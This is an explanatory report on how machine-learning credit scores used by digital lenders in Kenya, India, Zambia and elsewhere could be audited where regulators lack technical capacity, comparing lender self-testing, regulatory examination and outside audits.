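# Auditing machine learning credit models where regulators have little technical capacity

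## How digital lenders score borrowers and what an audit would check

Credit scoring means estimating from a person's records how likely they are to repay a loan. Banks usually rely on payslips and on credit bureaus, which collect repayment histories from lenders. Many adults in Kenya, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Zambia have too little of either for a conventional score, and lenders call them thin-file borrowers. Digital lenders reach these people through their mobile phones and score applicants on alternative data, which comes from sources other than credit bureaus and payslips, such as mobile-money records, text messages, airtime purchases and details of the phone. Most use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns associated with repayment in past loans.

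An audit of such a model systematically checks how it works and how its decisions affect borrowers. The regulators that license lenders in these countries often lack the staff, data or legal authority to carry one out. Researchers disagree about who should do the audits instead, and some doubt that the model is the right thing to audit.

Kenya leads Africa in digital lending. The World Bank's 2025 Global Findex, a survey of how adults use financial services, found that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers and 25% borrow in no other way (cited in Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, *Risk, Data, Alignment*, 2026). By February 2026, licensed digital lenders there had made 7.5 million loans worth KSh 133.5 billion, or about KSh 17,800 each, according to HapaKenya's *List of CBK Licensed Digital Loan Companies in Kenya April 2026* (2026). Business Today's *CBK Licenses 25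 Digital Credit Providers* puts the total at about KSh 150 billion by July. Both totals exclude banks and unlicensed apps, so the whole market is larger.

The practice has spread well beyond Kenya. In *Algorithmic Credit Scoring in Vietnam*, Lainez and Gardner (2023) describe a consumer finance market that barely existed ten years earlier, which finance companies built partly on algorithmic scores. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of responding financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk.

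### One loan, step by step

This example uses an invented Nairobi lender, Tausi Credit, and an invented customer, Achieng, who sells vegetables and has never had a bank loan. Tausi's figures are made up, but its methods are common.

Achieng installs the app and lets it read her text messages, her location and the details of her phone. Anyone can check which permissions the app requests by installing it, but only Tausi can show which of the data Tausi copies to its servers and how long it keeps them.

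Text messages are Tausi's most important source of data. Whenever Achieng sends or receives money through M-Pesa, the mobile-money service of the telephone company Safaricom, she gets a confirmation text. Safaricom holds more than 95% of the country's telecommunications and financial technology data, and outside lenders can't just look up her account, but Tausi can reconstruct much of it from the texts. Many practitioners interviewed by Mwesigwa and colleagues regarded this method, called SMS scraping, as the best source available. A parser, a program that recognises the standard wording of such messages, turns each text into a row with the date, the amount and whether the money came in or went out. It makes mistakes. If Achieng's brother sends her KSh 2,000 for a funeral, the parser may record it as income. An outsider could ask Tausi to run the parser on a few hundred messages already sorted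 by hand and report how often it errs.

Tausi then condenses the rows into features, the numbers that the model uses. Typical features would be average weekly income, the number of days the balance fell near zero, and the number of other lenders who sent texts in the past month. One Nairobi startup gave Mwesigwa and colleagues a scoring dataset with more than 80,000 rows and over 260 features.

Lenders can also score borrowers from their call and airtime records. M-Shwari, the savings and loan product that Safaricom and a Kenyan bank launched in 2012, based its scores partly on them. According to Lainez and Gardner, lenders take frequent airtime purchases as a sign of steady income and a monthly phone contract as a sign of more stability than prepaid cards, and they count calls from a residential area in a borrower's favour. Each of these is a proxy, a feature that stands in for something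 the lender did not record or is not allowed to use. A proxy for income can also be a proxy for gender if women in the area tend to own cheaper phones or share them. An auditor would request the full list of features, with a plain description of each.

To train the model, Tausi needs a label, the outcome that the model should predict. It chooses "repaid within 30 days" and marks each past loan yes or no. This choice is a business decision, though it looks technical. A borrower who pays on day 31 counts as a defaulter, while one who pays on day 29 with money borrowed from another app counts as a success. Tausi must also decide how to label a rollover, in which the borrower pays a further fee to extend the loan instead of repaying it. The written definition of the label may fit on half a page, but few documents would be more informative to an outsider.

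Training produces a model that takes Achieng's 260 features and returns an estimated probability of default, say 7%. As she is new, this is an application score. Data scientists commonly judge such models by how well they rank borrowers. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen repayer gets a safer score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Lenders often quote it as a Gini coefficient:

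Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

A model that ranks people at random has an AUC of 0.5 and a Gini of 0, and a perfect ranking gives 1 on both. Lainez and Gardner report that CredoLab, a Singaporean scoring firm, told lenders its phone-based scores reach a Gini of 0.40 to 0.50, against 0.25 to 0.30 for the traditional scores used in Asia. The equivalent AUCs are 0.70 to 0.75 and roughly 0.63 to 0.65. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and even at the top of the range the score rates a defaulter as safer than a repayer in one pair out of four. The Gini also doesn't measure the price of the loan or the borrower's finances afterwards. An auditor would want it calculated on loans that Tausi made after it finished training the model, and separately for different groups of borrowers.

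Next Tausi sets a cut-off, the highest default probability it will accept. Suppose that a loan of KSh 3,000 for 30 days carries a fee of KSh 450, that each loan costs KSh 150 to run, and that Tausi recovers nothing from defaulters. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is:

(1 − p) × 450 − p × 3,000 − 150

This is positive as long as p stays below 300 ÷ 3,450, or about 8.7%. Achieng, at 7%, gets the loan. If Tausi raises the fee to KSh 750, the limit moves to 600 ÷ 3,750, or 16%. The higher fee makes it profitable to lend to people who are much more likely to default, even though the model hasn't changed. The lower fee of 15% a month comes to 180% a year before compounding, which is consistent with the complaints Mwesigwa and colleagues record about Kenyan lenders charging annual rates above 100%. An outsider should ask for every past cut-off, its date and the fee schedule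 that applied at the time.

A separate rule turns the score into a credit limit. Achieng starts at KSh 3,000 and may borrow more if she repays. From then on, Tausi relies on a behavioural score based on her record as a customer, which soon counts for more than the texts on her phone. A regulator could request the table that links scores to limits and fees.

On day 30 Achieng repays, rolls the loan over for another KSh 450, or defaults. A default can stay on her record for years, because Tausi may report it to a credit bureau. By 2020 the Kenyan bureaus held negative listings on more than 2.6 million people, about 15% of whom owed less than two US dollars. An audit of this stage needs loan-level data, with one row for every loan showing its amount, fees, rollovers and days late, and a code that links each borrower's loans without revealing her name. Totals are not enough, because a 90% repayment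 rate looks the same whether each borrower took one loan or the same people borrowed every month to clear the last debt.

Every few months Tausi retrains the model on its newest loans, which show how approved applicants behaved but not how rejected ones would have. If an early version rejected most people with cheap phones, the next one will have few such people to learn from, and the mistake can persist. Some lenders therefore approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off. Borrowers also change their behaviour. Some Kenyans swap SIM cards or refinance one digital loan with another, so patterns in older loans stop holding. An auditor would look for a log of model versions, the data used to train each one, and the number of loans Tausi made to applicants below its cut-off.

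### The failures an audit looks for

A lender discriminates when it refuses members of a group, or charges them more, because of their membership in that group or a proxy for it. For example, Tausi approves 60% of men and 42% of women, although the women repay just as well. Dividing 42 by 60 gives a disparate-impact ratio of 0.70, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. A low ratio alone does not prove discrimination, since the two groups of applicants may differ in ways related to repayment, but it is a reason for an auditor to investigate.

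Predatory lending profits from loans that leave the borrower worse off. If Achieng rolls her loan over five times, she will have paid KSh 2,250 in fees and still owe the original KSh 3,000. This can happen even if the model made no error. A customer who can keep paying fees may be more profitable for Tausi than one who repays on time, and a very accurate model could help the company find more such customers.

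Specification gaming means meeting a stated target while defeating its purpose. Tausi promises an investor that 95% of its loans will be repaid within 30 days, then meets the target by counting each rollover as a repayment. A data science team can also do this unintentionally by pursuing a higher Gini on a badly chosen label. Mwesigwa and colleagues saw practitioners in Nairobi negotiate what counted as good performance.

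A single loan book can show discrimination, predatory lending and specification gaming at once, but an auditor needs different records to detect each. Auditors can detect discrimination by comparing groups of applicants, and predatory lending by examining the histories of individual borrowers. To detect specification gaming, they have to compare the definition of the model's target with what happened to the people the target was supposed to protect.

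### Who carries out the audit and what they can see

In a first-party audit, the lender tests its own model, and at Tausi the risk team does this. The team has every record and knows where the weak points are, but it works for the people who would pay to fix any problem it finds. In a second-party audit, the lender or its funder hires someone. A development bank that has lent Tausi money might send a consultant, who will see whatever the contract provides for. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the lender and its funder, such as a university team, a civil society group or a firm that answers to the regulator.

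Independence does not bring access with it. What an auditor can establish depends heavily on what the lender hands over.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome records only | One row per application and loan, with decision, amount, fees, dates and rollovers | Gaps in approval between groups, total cost to each borrower, repeat borrowing | Why the model treated two applicants differently |
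| Ability to query the model | A way to submit test applications and read the scores | Whether changing one feature, such as the phone model, changes the score | Errors in the label, or groups missing from the training data |
| Model with its training data | The model itself, the past loans and the labels | Bad labels, missing groups, the effect of removing a feature | Harm outside the lender's records, such as debts to other apps |

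Each level of access has practical difficulties. Outcome records can show a gap between men and women only if someone recorded which applicants were women. With query access, an auditor who changes Achieng's phone but leaves her other 259 features alone may create an applicant who could not exist. The auditor also has to trust that the tested model is the one making real decisions. Full access requires staff who can rebuild a model, and it means handling thousands of people's private messages. Lenders sometimes offer an explainer instead of full access, which is a simplified description of the model. Its value depends on how closely it matches the model's actual decisions.

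Auditors can often identify predatory lending with the least technical form of access. A spreadsheet of Achieng's five rollovers shows the harm more directly than any test of the model would.

### What little supervisory capacity means

A regulator may employ experienced bank inspectors but no data scientists, and may receive each lender's quarterly totals but no data on individual loans. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a research body housed at the World Bank, lists data systems that cannot handle detailed records as one reason authorities in poorer countries struggle to monitor digital credit. Among supervisors there, 41% cite limited IT capacity as a barrier to buying tools that would help, 40% cite limited data skills, and 60% worry about their budgets.

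Some lenders operate without a licence. The Central Bank of Kenya gained authority over digital lenders only through a 2021 amendment and 2022 regulations, which it aimed at costly loans, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal data (*Regulatory Impact Assessment*, 2026). The bank's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) reports 252 licensed lenders and more than 800 applications since March 2022.

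A supervisor may have no power to demand a lender's model, even if the lender is licensed. In its guidance on digital credit, the World Bank notes that lenders block or hamper regulators by claiming that their algorithms are proprietary. It adds that regulators typically find examining the algorithms too technical and fear taking action, and it recommends regular audits by outside experts.

In a survey published in April 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 130 financial authorities what limits their monitoring of AI in finance. It compared how the 79 authorities in emerging and developing economies and the 51 in advanced economies rated themselves.

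| Constraint that the authority reported | Emerging and developing economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal expertise or resources | 75% | 57% |
| Insufficient technical expertise in AI | 62% | 41% |
| Insufficient tools, infrastructure or data standards | 48% | 35% |
| No standard measures of fairness, explainability or risk | 43% | 39% |
| Insufficient funding | 38% | 20% |
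| No clear mandate or legal authority | 29% | 22% |
| Reluctance or slow response from firms | 8% | 8% |

The shortages are less severe in richer countries, but more than half of the authorities there still report too little expertise or too few resources. The figure for reluctant firms may be too low, because only 24% of the authorities surveyed collect any data on how the industry uses AI, and many of the others may never have asked a firm for something it would refuse. Only 5% (six of 114) collect data on discrimination, exclusion and bias, and 59% have no plans to start within two years. Of the lenders that answered, 65% do not monitor their own models for bias.

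The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* draws on a 2025 survey of 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies, 17 of them African. Almost half lack the systems, resources and processes to monitor how their financial sectors use AI. Nine of the African authorities named a lack of in-house expertise to assess vendors' AI tools for their own use as a leading concern. An authority that cannot assess a tool it might buy is unlikely to do better with a lender's secret model. Credit scoring and underwriting are the second most common use of AI among financial institutions in the African countries surveyed. One African authority had received complaints about automated underwriting but had not decided how to respond.

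The situation is similar worldwide. S&P Global's *Closing the Gap* cites a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors, in which 54% said they could not adequately assess or oversee AI-based models.

These are all self-ratings, and they cover AI in finance as a whole. Credit scoring mostly uses older and simpler techniques than the chatbots that now worry supervisors, so a regulator with two or three good analysts may be better able to audit credit models than its self-rating suggests. But the authorities with the fewest staff are probably the least likely to return a questionnaire.

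### Four views on who should check

Some would leave the testing to lenders, who have the data and employ the people who built the models. Others want the regulator to examine the model itself, with the legal power to demand it and staff who can understand it. Supporters of independent auditing want specialists whom neither the lender nor its funders control to do the work. Sceptics of model audits would regulate the loan instead of inspecting the model, for example by capping total fees or limiting rollovers.

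## The case for lenders testing their own models

The argument for leaving the tests to lenders starts with the people banks have ignored. About three billion people have too little credit history to borrow formally, according to *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), a study by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies for the World Bank Group. Women are overrepresented among them. The IFC and Women's World Banking, a non-profit that works on women's access to finance, see alternative data as the way for these people to get credit. Both expect lenders to do much of the work of finding bias, though neither wants regulators to stay out entirely.

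Lenders have the records needed to test their models. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, checked a scoring method for fairness on African data using a survey of bank account ownership as a stand-in, because no public African dataset of loan defaults covered borrowers' gender, education and location well enough. Lenders are also the first to notice when a model stops working. Kelly and Mirpourian (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias, Financial Inclusion, and Gender*, a primer for Women's World Banking, interviewed one lender that stopped serving new customers during the Covid-19 pandemic because its algorithms no longer predicted who would repay. An auditor who visited once a year might not have noticed the failure for months.

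Lenders also have a financial reason to look for mistakes, since they lose income whenever they turn away a good borrower. Altiorem's *Gender intentional credit scoring* reports that at TymeBank in South Africa, 6.4% of women's loans went bad, compared with 8.1% of men's, under identical conditions. With separate cut-offs for women and men, the bank could have raised approvals from 79% to 83% while keeping bad loans at 5% of the portfolio.

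The remaining argument concerns cost. Tausi Credit, the invented Nairobi lender, charges KSh 450 on a loan of KSh 3,000. On a customer with a 7% probability of default it expects to earn:

0.93 × 450 − 0.07 × 3,000 − 150 = KSh 58.50

The fixed cost of an outside audit weighs most on the smallest lenders. If an audit cost KSh 5 million a year, a lender making two million loans a year would pay KSh 2.50 per loan. One making 20,000 would pay KSh 250, more than four times its profit per loan, and would have to raise its fees or close. The audit fee is hypothetical, and evidence on what small lenders would really pay is scarce. Many African firms would struggle to absorb a fixed cost. Of those the IFC studied, 29% had raised no outside funding, the highest share of any region.

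Kelly and Mirpourian add that an ethical or business argument may be the only way to get fair lending where a regulator lacks capacity or where regulation would hold back innovation. One of their interviewees asked, "Who would even ask to see an algorithm?"

### Do alternative data predict repayment?

This case depends on phone records predicting who repays. The best-known early test, *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017), studied customers of a South American telephone company that was moving them from prepaid plans to monthly bills. Each customer could run up about $30 a month before paying, which amounts to a small loan. Of the 7,068 customers in the sample, 11% defaulted, meaning they fell more than 15 days behind.

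The study largely avoided the usual lack of data on rejected applicants. The company wanted to learn about risk, so it accepted customers from across the range of credit records, including 15% with no record. The researchers could therefore test any scoring rule on people whom a stricter lender would have refused.

The researchers turned records of calls and texts, without the contents, into about 5,500 features, such as how regularly a person used the phone and how far they travelled. Customers their most cautious model ranked in the riskiest fifth were 2.8 times as likely to default as those in the safest fifth. Accepting the safer half of customers with credit records would have led to a default rate of 9.7% if the company had ranked them using credit bureau data, and 8.3% if it had used phone data. Among people with no credit record who scored as well on phone data as that safer half,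 6.6% defaulted.

The researchers then trained the models on customers who joined early and tested them on those who joined later, as a lender would have to do.

| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau data | 0.51–0.57 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Phone data, random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Phone data, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Phone data, random forest comparing only customers who joined in the same week | 0.62 | 0.64 |
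| Phone data, linear regression comparing only customers who joined in the same week | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The logistic regression had the most impressive result and the largest drop, with its Gini coefficient falling from 0.52 to 0.20 because some of the patterns it had learned held only in particular weeks. The phone models still outperformed the bureau models, though some only narrowly. The customers also used their phones more than the average person in the country, and a phone bill differs from a cash loan because the phone company can cut off the line. Grissen had worked for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a scoring company that was a partner in the study.

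Later researchers have mostly confirmed that such data help. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) found that purchases through a delivery app predicted creditworthiness among a Mexican lender's customers who had no credit history. The version due to appear in a journal under the same title (Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model trained to predict profit earned the lender about as much as one trained to predict default. In a Rwandan study by Shema, which Mwesigwa and colleagues cite, airtime top-ups alone gave results comparable to those from much more intrusive data. If that holds elsewhere, lenders could collect far less data than they do.

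Better prediction can lead to more approvals. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael compared a fintech platform's decisions with those of a traditional model and found that applicants would have been 70% more likely to be rejected under the traditional model. The borrowers who gained most had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default.

Phone data can identify good borrowers whom banks miss, but lenders have to choose to serve them, and the evidence that they do is weaker. Chioda and colleagues observe that fintech lenders still lend mainly to people with a formal credit history and feed conventional bureau scores into their algorithms.

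### What the IFC found

For its May 2026 study, the IFC interviewed more than 30 people in the industry and mapped 448 firms that score borrowers on alternative data. About 78% of the firms mention low-income or thin-file borrowers in their public material, and 12% mention women. Because the mapping relies on what firms publish about themselves, it is better evidence of how they want to be seen than of whom they serve.

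The strongest new data come from Eshandi, a Zambian lender that scores people on their mobile-money records. It gave the IFC anonymised records of more than one million loan applications from 2024, covering about 300,000 borrowers. Its model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and automatically approves anyone above 0.9. Eshandi approved about 850,000 of the applications, for loans averaging $20.

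Women scored 0.0006 higher than men of the same age and location on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.0012 higher among rural borrowers. The difference is statistically significant because the comparison included 325,993 people, but it would change very few decisions. Women also took about 0.15 more repeat loans each on average, and 25% of them had four or more, compared with 22% of men. The IFC interprets this as a sign of reliability, though people also borrow again when they are short of money.

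More than 150,000 applications were rejected, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Suppose Eshandi's model misjudges women who share a phone with their husbands, because the phone data mixes the couple's spending. Those women score below the 0.9 cut-off, get no loan and leave no repayment record. The women who do get loans are the ones the model judges accurately, and their average score can look excellent. The IFC comparison of scores appears to cover only borrowers, since its typical score of 0.96 is above the cut-off and its sample size matches the number of borrowers. The study doesn't report approval rates for women and men. The score is also the model's own prediction, so a higher score for women doesn't show that the prediction was right.

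Vexi, a Mexican credit card company, supplements bureau records with alternative data, such as how often an applicant presses backspace while typing in sensitive details like income. In 2025 it surveyed more than 7,000 of its customers and shared the results with the IFC. About 65% of Vexi's customers are borrowing formally for the first time, which supports the claim about inclusion. Men and women started with credit limits of about $65, and among customers of four years or more the average had reached $350 for women and $320 for men. But only about a quarter of cardholders are women, and the surveys left out rejected applicants and people who had given up the card.

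### A self-test, step by step

Women's World Banking has published a method that a lender can follow. Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly, in *Check Your Bias!*, set out four steps.

The lender first defines fairness, for example that women and men with similar risk should have the same chance of a loan. It then picks three or four control variables, which are facts that indicate creditworthiness regardless of the applicant's gender. The paper treats income as a valid control, but not location or the number of Facebook friends. Next, the lender answers six yes-or-no questions about its past applicants. Finally, it estimates how much money each gap costs the company and how many people it shuts out.

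The method was tried on three lenders between 2021 and 2023, in collaboration with the University of Zurich. One was a large Mexican bank given the pseudonym Banco Anonimo. Its algorithm sorts small-business applicants into low, medium and high risk. Low-risk applicants usually get the loan. Medium-risk applicants often receive a home visit or video call, after which a loan officer decides. The bank turns down most high-risk applicants. Its scores run from 468 to 665.

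| Do women and men have the same... | Answer at Banco Anonimo |
|---|---|
| Average score, among approved applicants? | No: women 561, men 554 |
| Chance of an offer? | No: women about 1.5 percentage points higher |
| Loan amount? | No: women about 120 pesos ($6) more |
| Interest rate? | Yes |
| Collateral? | Yes |
| Average score, among rejected applicants? | No: women 545, men 539 |

The lender counts the yes answers on the scorecard, and the guide rates one or two as "highly biased". Banco Anonimo has two. Yet the guide describes all three lenders as "mostly fair", and the gaps in offers and amounts at this bank favour women. The scorecard counts a $6 difference in loan size as much as it would a large gap in approvals, so the total is a poor measure of how serious the problem is.

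The last row shows that the women the bank rejected looked safer than the men it rejected. That alone proves little, because women scored higher among approved applicants too. So the auditors used reject inference, a set of techniques for estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. In the simplest version, they fit a model to the repayment records of approved applicants and apply it to rejected applicants. If the model gives a rejected applicant less than a 10% chance of falling seriously behind, they count her as someone who should have had the loan.

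By this test, the bank was wrongly rejecting a larger share of women than of comparable men. The gap was widest among women who had received home visits, which suggests that the loan officers were responsible rather than the algorithm.

Reject inference assumes that rejected applicants behave like approved applicants with the same recorded details. If a loan officer turned someone down because of something they saw on a home visit and never wrote down, the estimate will be too optimistic. The only sure check is to lend to some rejected applicants and see whether they repay. The auditors proposed that the bank approve a random selection of borderline rejects. They also proposed showing the algorithm's scores to some officers to see whether this made their decisions fairer. The bank did neither, because both plans were "superseded by other organizational priorities". J-PAL, a research network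 that runs randomised trials, is running a similar test in the Dominican Republic. It involves women who would qualify under only one of two scoring models, a standard one and one built for women, and researchers randomly decide which of them get access to credit. The results are not yet available.

The choice of control variables can also determine an audit's result. At Lendingkart, an Indian lender with a fully automated process, women were less likely than men to get a loan. The gap disappeared once the auditors excluded applications that had failed the company's policy rules, for instance because the applicant had falsely claimed to own the business. Some of these women seem to have applied on behalf of male relatives. Rejecting false ownership claims is reasonable, but a lender that chooses its own controls could explain away a gap caused by an unreasonable rule in the same way.

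Some lenders test their models without outside help. Kaleidofin, an Indian company whose credit score has been used in more than 7.5 million loans, told the IFC that it checks its models by gender, income and geography. It compares AUC, precision (the share of people predicted to repay who do) and recall (the share of actual repayers the model correctly identifies) across groups. It also looks for bias by religion and caste. The company considers formal gender tests less practical because 97% of its borrowers are women, but the other 3% should still include thousands of men, enough for a basic comparison. These tests are sensible, but a model can have the same AUC for men and women and still approve them at different rates. Calculating recall also requires knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid.

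### The objections, and the reply

The IFC itself supplies much of the evidence against relying on lenders. One firm told its researchers, "We have not yet performed a formal gender fairness audit." An earlier IFC survey found that only about 60% of fintech companies collect data by sex, and far fewer use it in their models. In the Financial Alliance for Women's *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring*, Sean Higgins points out that a lender that ignores gender cannot build in checks against discrimination. One lender told Kelly and Mirpourian that its model was unbiased because it did not receive the applicant's gender, but such a model can still discriminate through proxies. Another interviewee kept meeting lenders who did not know how their own scores worked.

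Some companies also try to escape regulation. According to several of the IFC interviews, providers avoid calling their products "credit scores" and sell them as analytics or advice, which leaves the licensed lender responsible for the decision. Companies that do this to escape the rules are unlikely to volunteer bad test results.

Banco Anonimo had outside experts, a clear finding and a commercial reason to act, but it still shelved the remedy. The profit motive also gives a lender a reason to find the good customers it rejects, but much less reason to find the customers it harms while they keep paying. All three of the guide's worked cases are closer to second-party audits than to self-tests, because Women's World Banking and the University of Zurich did the analysis with a grant from data.org. The cases show that a willing lender can learn a lot from its own records, but they are much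 weaker evidence that lenders will do this alone.

Supporters reply that in many countries the alternative is no testing at all. A lender that checks its scores every quarter and looks at which of its top 20 variables correlate with gender, as one of Kelly and Mirpourian's interviewees did, will find more than a regulator with no data scientists. Supporters admit that testing may stop when the staff who care about it leave, so they want lenders to write it into company policy. They also expect regulation to tighten. One data science team already follows the standards of the strictest country where it works, and Mirpourian and colleagues advise others to prepare for regulation too.

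That reply is a persuasive argument for self-testing, but a less persuasive one for relying on self-testing alone. The expectation of regulation motivates lenders to test only if they take the regulator seriously, and the argument for self-testing is strongest in places without such a regulator. The IFC proposes a compromise, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries its model on real customers under a regulator's supervision before a wider launch. Eshandi takes part in Zambia's, and the IFC credits sandboxes in Kenya and the Philippines with making regulators more comfortable with machine learning scores. The lender still runs the tests, but someone at the regulator has to understand the results well enough to reject the model.

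## The case for the regulator examining the model

Central banks already examine the models that commercial banks use to measure their own risks. The Reserve Bank of India's (2026) Directions on how commercial banks set money aside for bad loans include a chapter on model risk, which starts with an inventory of every model and a system for sorting models by risk. Those models estimate how much a bank will lose when borrowers like Achieng default. Supporters of regulatory examination would also have regulators examine the model that decides whether she gets a loan.

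A bank suffers from its own bad loss model, so it has a reason to fix it. It may have less reason to fix a bad approval model, because the people hurt by it may never become customers. A regulator can also compel a reluctant firm to answer and compare firms with one another, which a lender testing itself cannot do. If nine lenders approve women and men at similar rates and a tenth doesn't, the regulator can require the tenth to explain the difference.

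Nydia Remolina of Singapore Management University argues that financial regulators should test credit scoring models themselves and hold banks and other lenders to the same standard. Her paper, *The Role of Financial Regulators in the Governance of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, whose abstract appeared on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog, compares the approaches of eight jurisdictions, including Kenya, Brazil and the European Union. She concluded that none of them solves the problems of discrimination, exclusion and weak oversight of alternative data. In her view, AI laws and governance guidelines are not enough.

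### What India expects of its lenders

India offers a detailed recent example of how a regulator might start. Its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, published draft principles for credit models in August 2024 (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). A committee then examined AI in finance more broadly, and the central bank released its findings, the FREE-AI report, in August 2025 (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). The committee set out seven principles and 26 recommendations (Outlook Money, *RBI panel proposes ethical AI framework for financial sector*, 2025). They include AI policies approved by each firm's board, consumer protection specific to AI, and audit mechanisms (Law.asia, *RBI issues FREE-AI framework as roadmap for finance sector*, 2025). The committee also recommended that regulators build up their own skills, but none of its recommendations are binding.

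The Reserve Bank went further in June 2026 with a draft covering models of every kind, and it issued the final version on 3 December. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the final guidance applies to banks, non-bank lenders of every size and credit bureaus. The details come from the June draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026). If Tausi Credit were an Indian non-bank lender, the draft would have these consequences:

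| Subject | What the draft expects | What Tausi would show an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | An entry for every model, in use or retired, naming its owner, developer, validator, approver and intended use | Entries for the default model, the cut-off and the table that turns scores into credit limits |
| Documentation | Records kept for at least ten years after a model's retirement, and a log of changes | The version that scored Achieng, even if she complains years later |
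| Validation | A check before and after launch by someone who did not build, own or use the model | A report that reached the board's risk committee within three months |
| Bias | A fairness assessment where a model could treat some customers unfairly, then recalibration or redesign | A comparison of women and men, designed by Tausi |
| Explanation | A minimum standard of explainability, higher for decisions that greatly affect customers | Tausi's own standard, with evidence that the model meets it |
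| Bought-in models | Validation by the lender, whatever certificate the seller provides, and a contract that gives the supervisor audit rights | The contract and the seller's technical documents |

The draft's unusually wide definition of a model covers rules and spreadsheets that materially affect decisions, whether or not the lender regards them as models. Tausi's cut-off therefore belongs in the inventory, although a data scientist would call it a setting. The definition also partly addresses a problem the IFC described, that scoring firms avoid the term "credit score" to stay clear of regulation, because an Indian lender using such a product would have to list and validate it under any name.

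The validator may be one of Tausi's own employees, so validation remains a first-party audit with a formal separation of roles. The regulator checks that someone validated the model and that the board read the result, which takes far less skill than rebuilding the model. An inspector can see from a change log that nobody validated the March version, and can compare the model's written purpose with the label Tausi chose.

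The draft leaves almost everything about bias to the lender. It contains no list of groups to compare, no measure of fairness and no maximum gap between groups. The Reserve Bank separately requires lenders to adopt a Fair Practices Code that bars discrimination by race, caste, religion, gender, marital status, age, financial status and physical disability, as Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan and Mahesh Hariharan explain in an opinion piece for Nasscom, India's software industry association. That list is a starting point, but an inspector would struggle to apply all of it to a credit score, which exists largely to tell applicants apart by their financial status. Narayanan and Hariharan also doubt that Western fairness measures suit India, where a state may subsidise loans to disadvantaged castes while the central government does not, and a lender that follows such a scheme will deliberately treat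 castes differently.

Another line in the draft bars lenders from using any model that harms consumers, but the Reserve Bank did not define harm there. An inspector could apply the rule to Achieng's five rollovers, while Tausi's lawyers could argue that it covers only miscalculations.

The provisions on models that lenders buy address the obstacle the World Bank described, where firms refuse inspection because their algorithms are proprietary. Under the draft, the lender's contract with the seller should give the supervisor a right of audit, "either directly or through external experts", so a regulator with no data scientists could hire some. If the seller still discloses too little, the lender should identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for example by limiting its use of the model, but the draft does not tell the lender to stop using it.

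The draft's weakness is its legal form. It sets out only what lenders "should" do, and the Reserve Bank's Directions prevail where the two conflict. An Indian bank's loss models therefore fall under binding rules, while its approval models fall mainly under guidance. Lenders may still take the guidance seriously because they need the Reserve Bank's licences, but this incentive is weaker in a country whose supervisor rarely visits. Nobody can judge enforcement yet, because the final text is only days old. The Reserve Bank has said that further requirements for AI may follow, but has not given a date.

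### Advice, licences and reasons for refusal

The World Bank's non-binding guidance on digital credit goes further than India on the rights of applicants. Besides regular outside audits, it recommends that regulators apply anti-discrimination rules to algorithms and require controls on bias while lenders develop and use them. It also recommends that lenders tell people when an algorithm is involved and explain its decisions, and that applicants be able to ask for a human to step in. The guidance acknowledges that regulators should police lending algorithms but mostly do not.

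Some authorities exercise control through licensing. The World Bank reports that when the European Central Bank decides whether to license a fintech lender, it considers whether the lender can audit the scoring it outsources. Licensing lets an authority question applicants before they make their first loan, when they most want to cooperate, and threaten to withdraw the licence later, but the authority still has to ask good questions.

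A duty to explain refusals requires less expertise from the regulator, because applicants help find the errors. Suppose Tausi refuses Achieng and has to state its main reasons, one of which is "irregular income". Achieng knows that the KSh 2,000 from her brother was for a funeral, and she can say so. If hundreds of applicants make the same complaint, the regulator learns that Tausi's parser misreads family transfers, without having to examine the model.

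The United States has the strictest version of this rule among the World Bank's examples. Lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if a complex model made the decision, and they may not use technology that prevents this. This rule is law, but the World Bank notes that the agency that enforces it, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, faces being cut back or closed. India's draft has no equivalent duty. It would give customers who deal directly with an AI system a warning about its limits and the option of reaching a person.

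A lender's explanation of a credit decision can also be true but of no use to the borrower. Narayanan and Hariharan describe Amarjit, a 29-year-old contractor in Punjab, and Srikanth, a 30-year-old freelancer in Bengaluru, who had similar education and incomes but received different credit limits from the same app. When Amarjit complained, the company told him that his credit file lacked sufficient data and that he should apply again. A regulator that wants useful explanations has to specify how detailed they must be and read a sample of them.

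All this assumes officials who can discuss technical matters with a lender, and even rich countries cannot count on having them. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that a US non-profit prepared with large banks, notes that familiarity with machine learning has varied widely among lenders and regulatory staff. It also warns against testing a score in isolation, since other rules and human decisions can limit or override it. The loan officers at Banco Anonimo, the Mexican bank whose home visits seemed to work against women, are an example.

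### What to ask for when nobody can read the whole model

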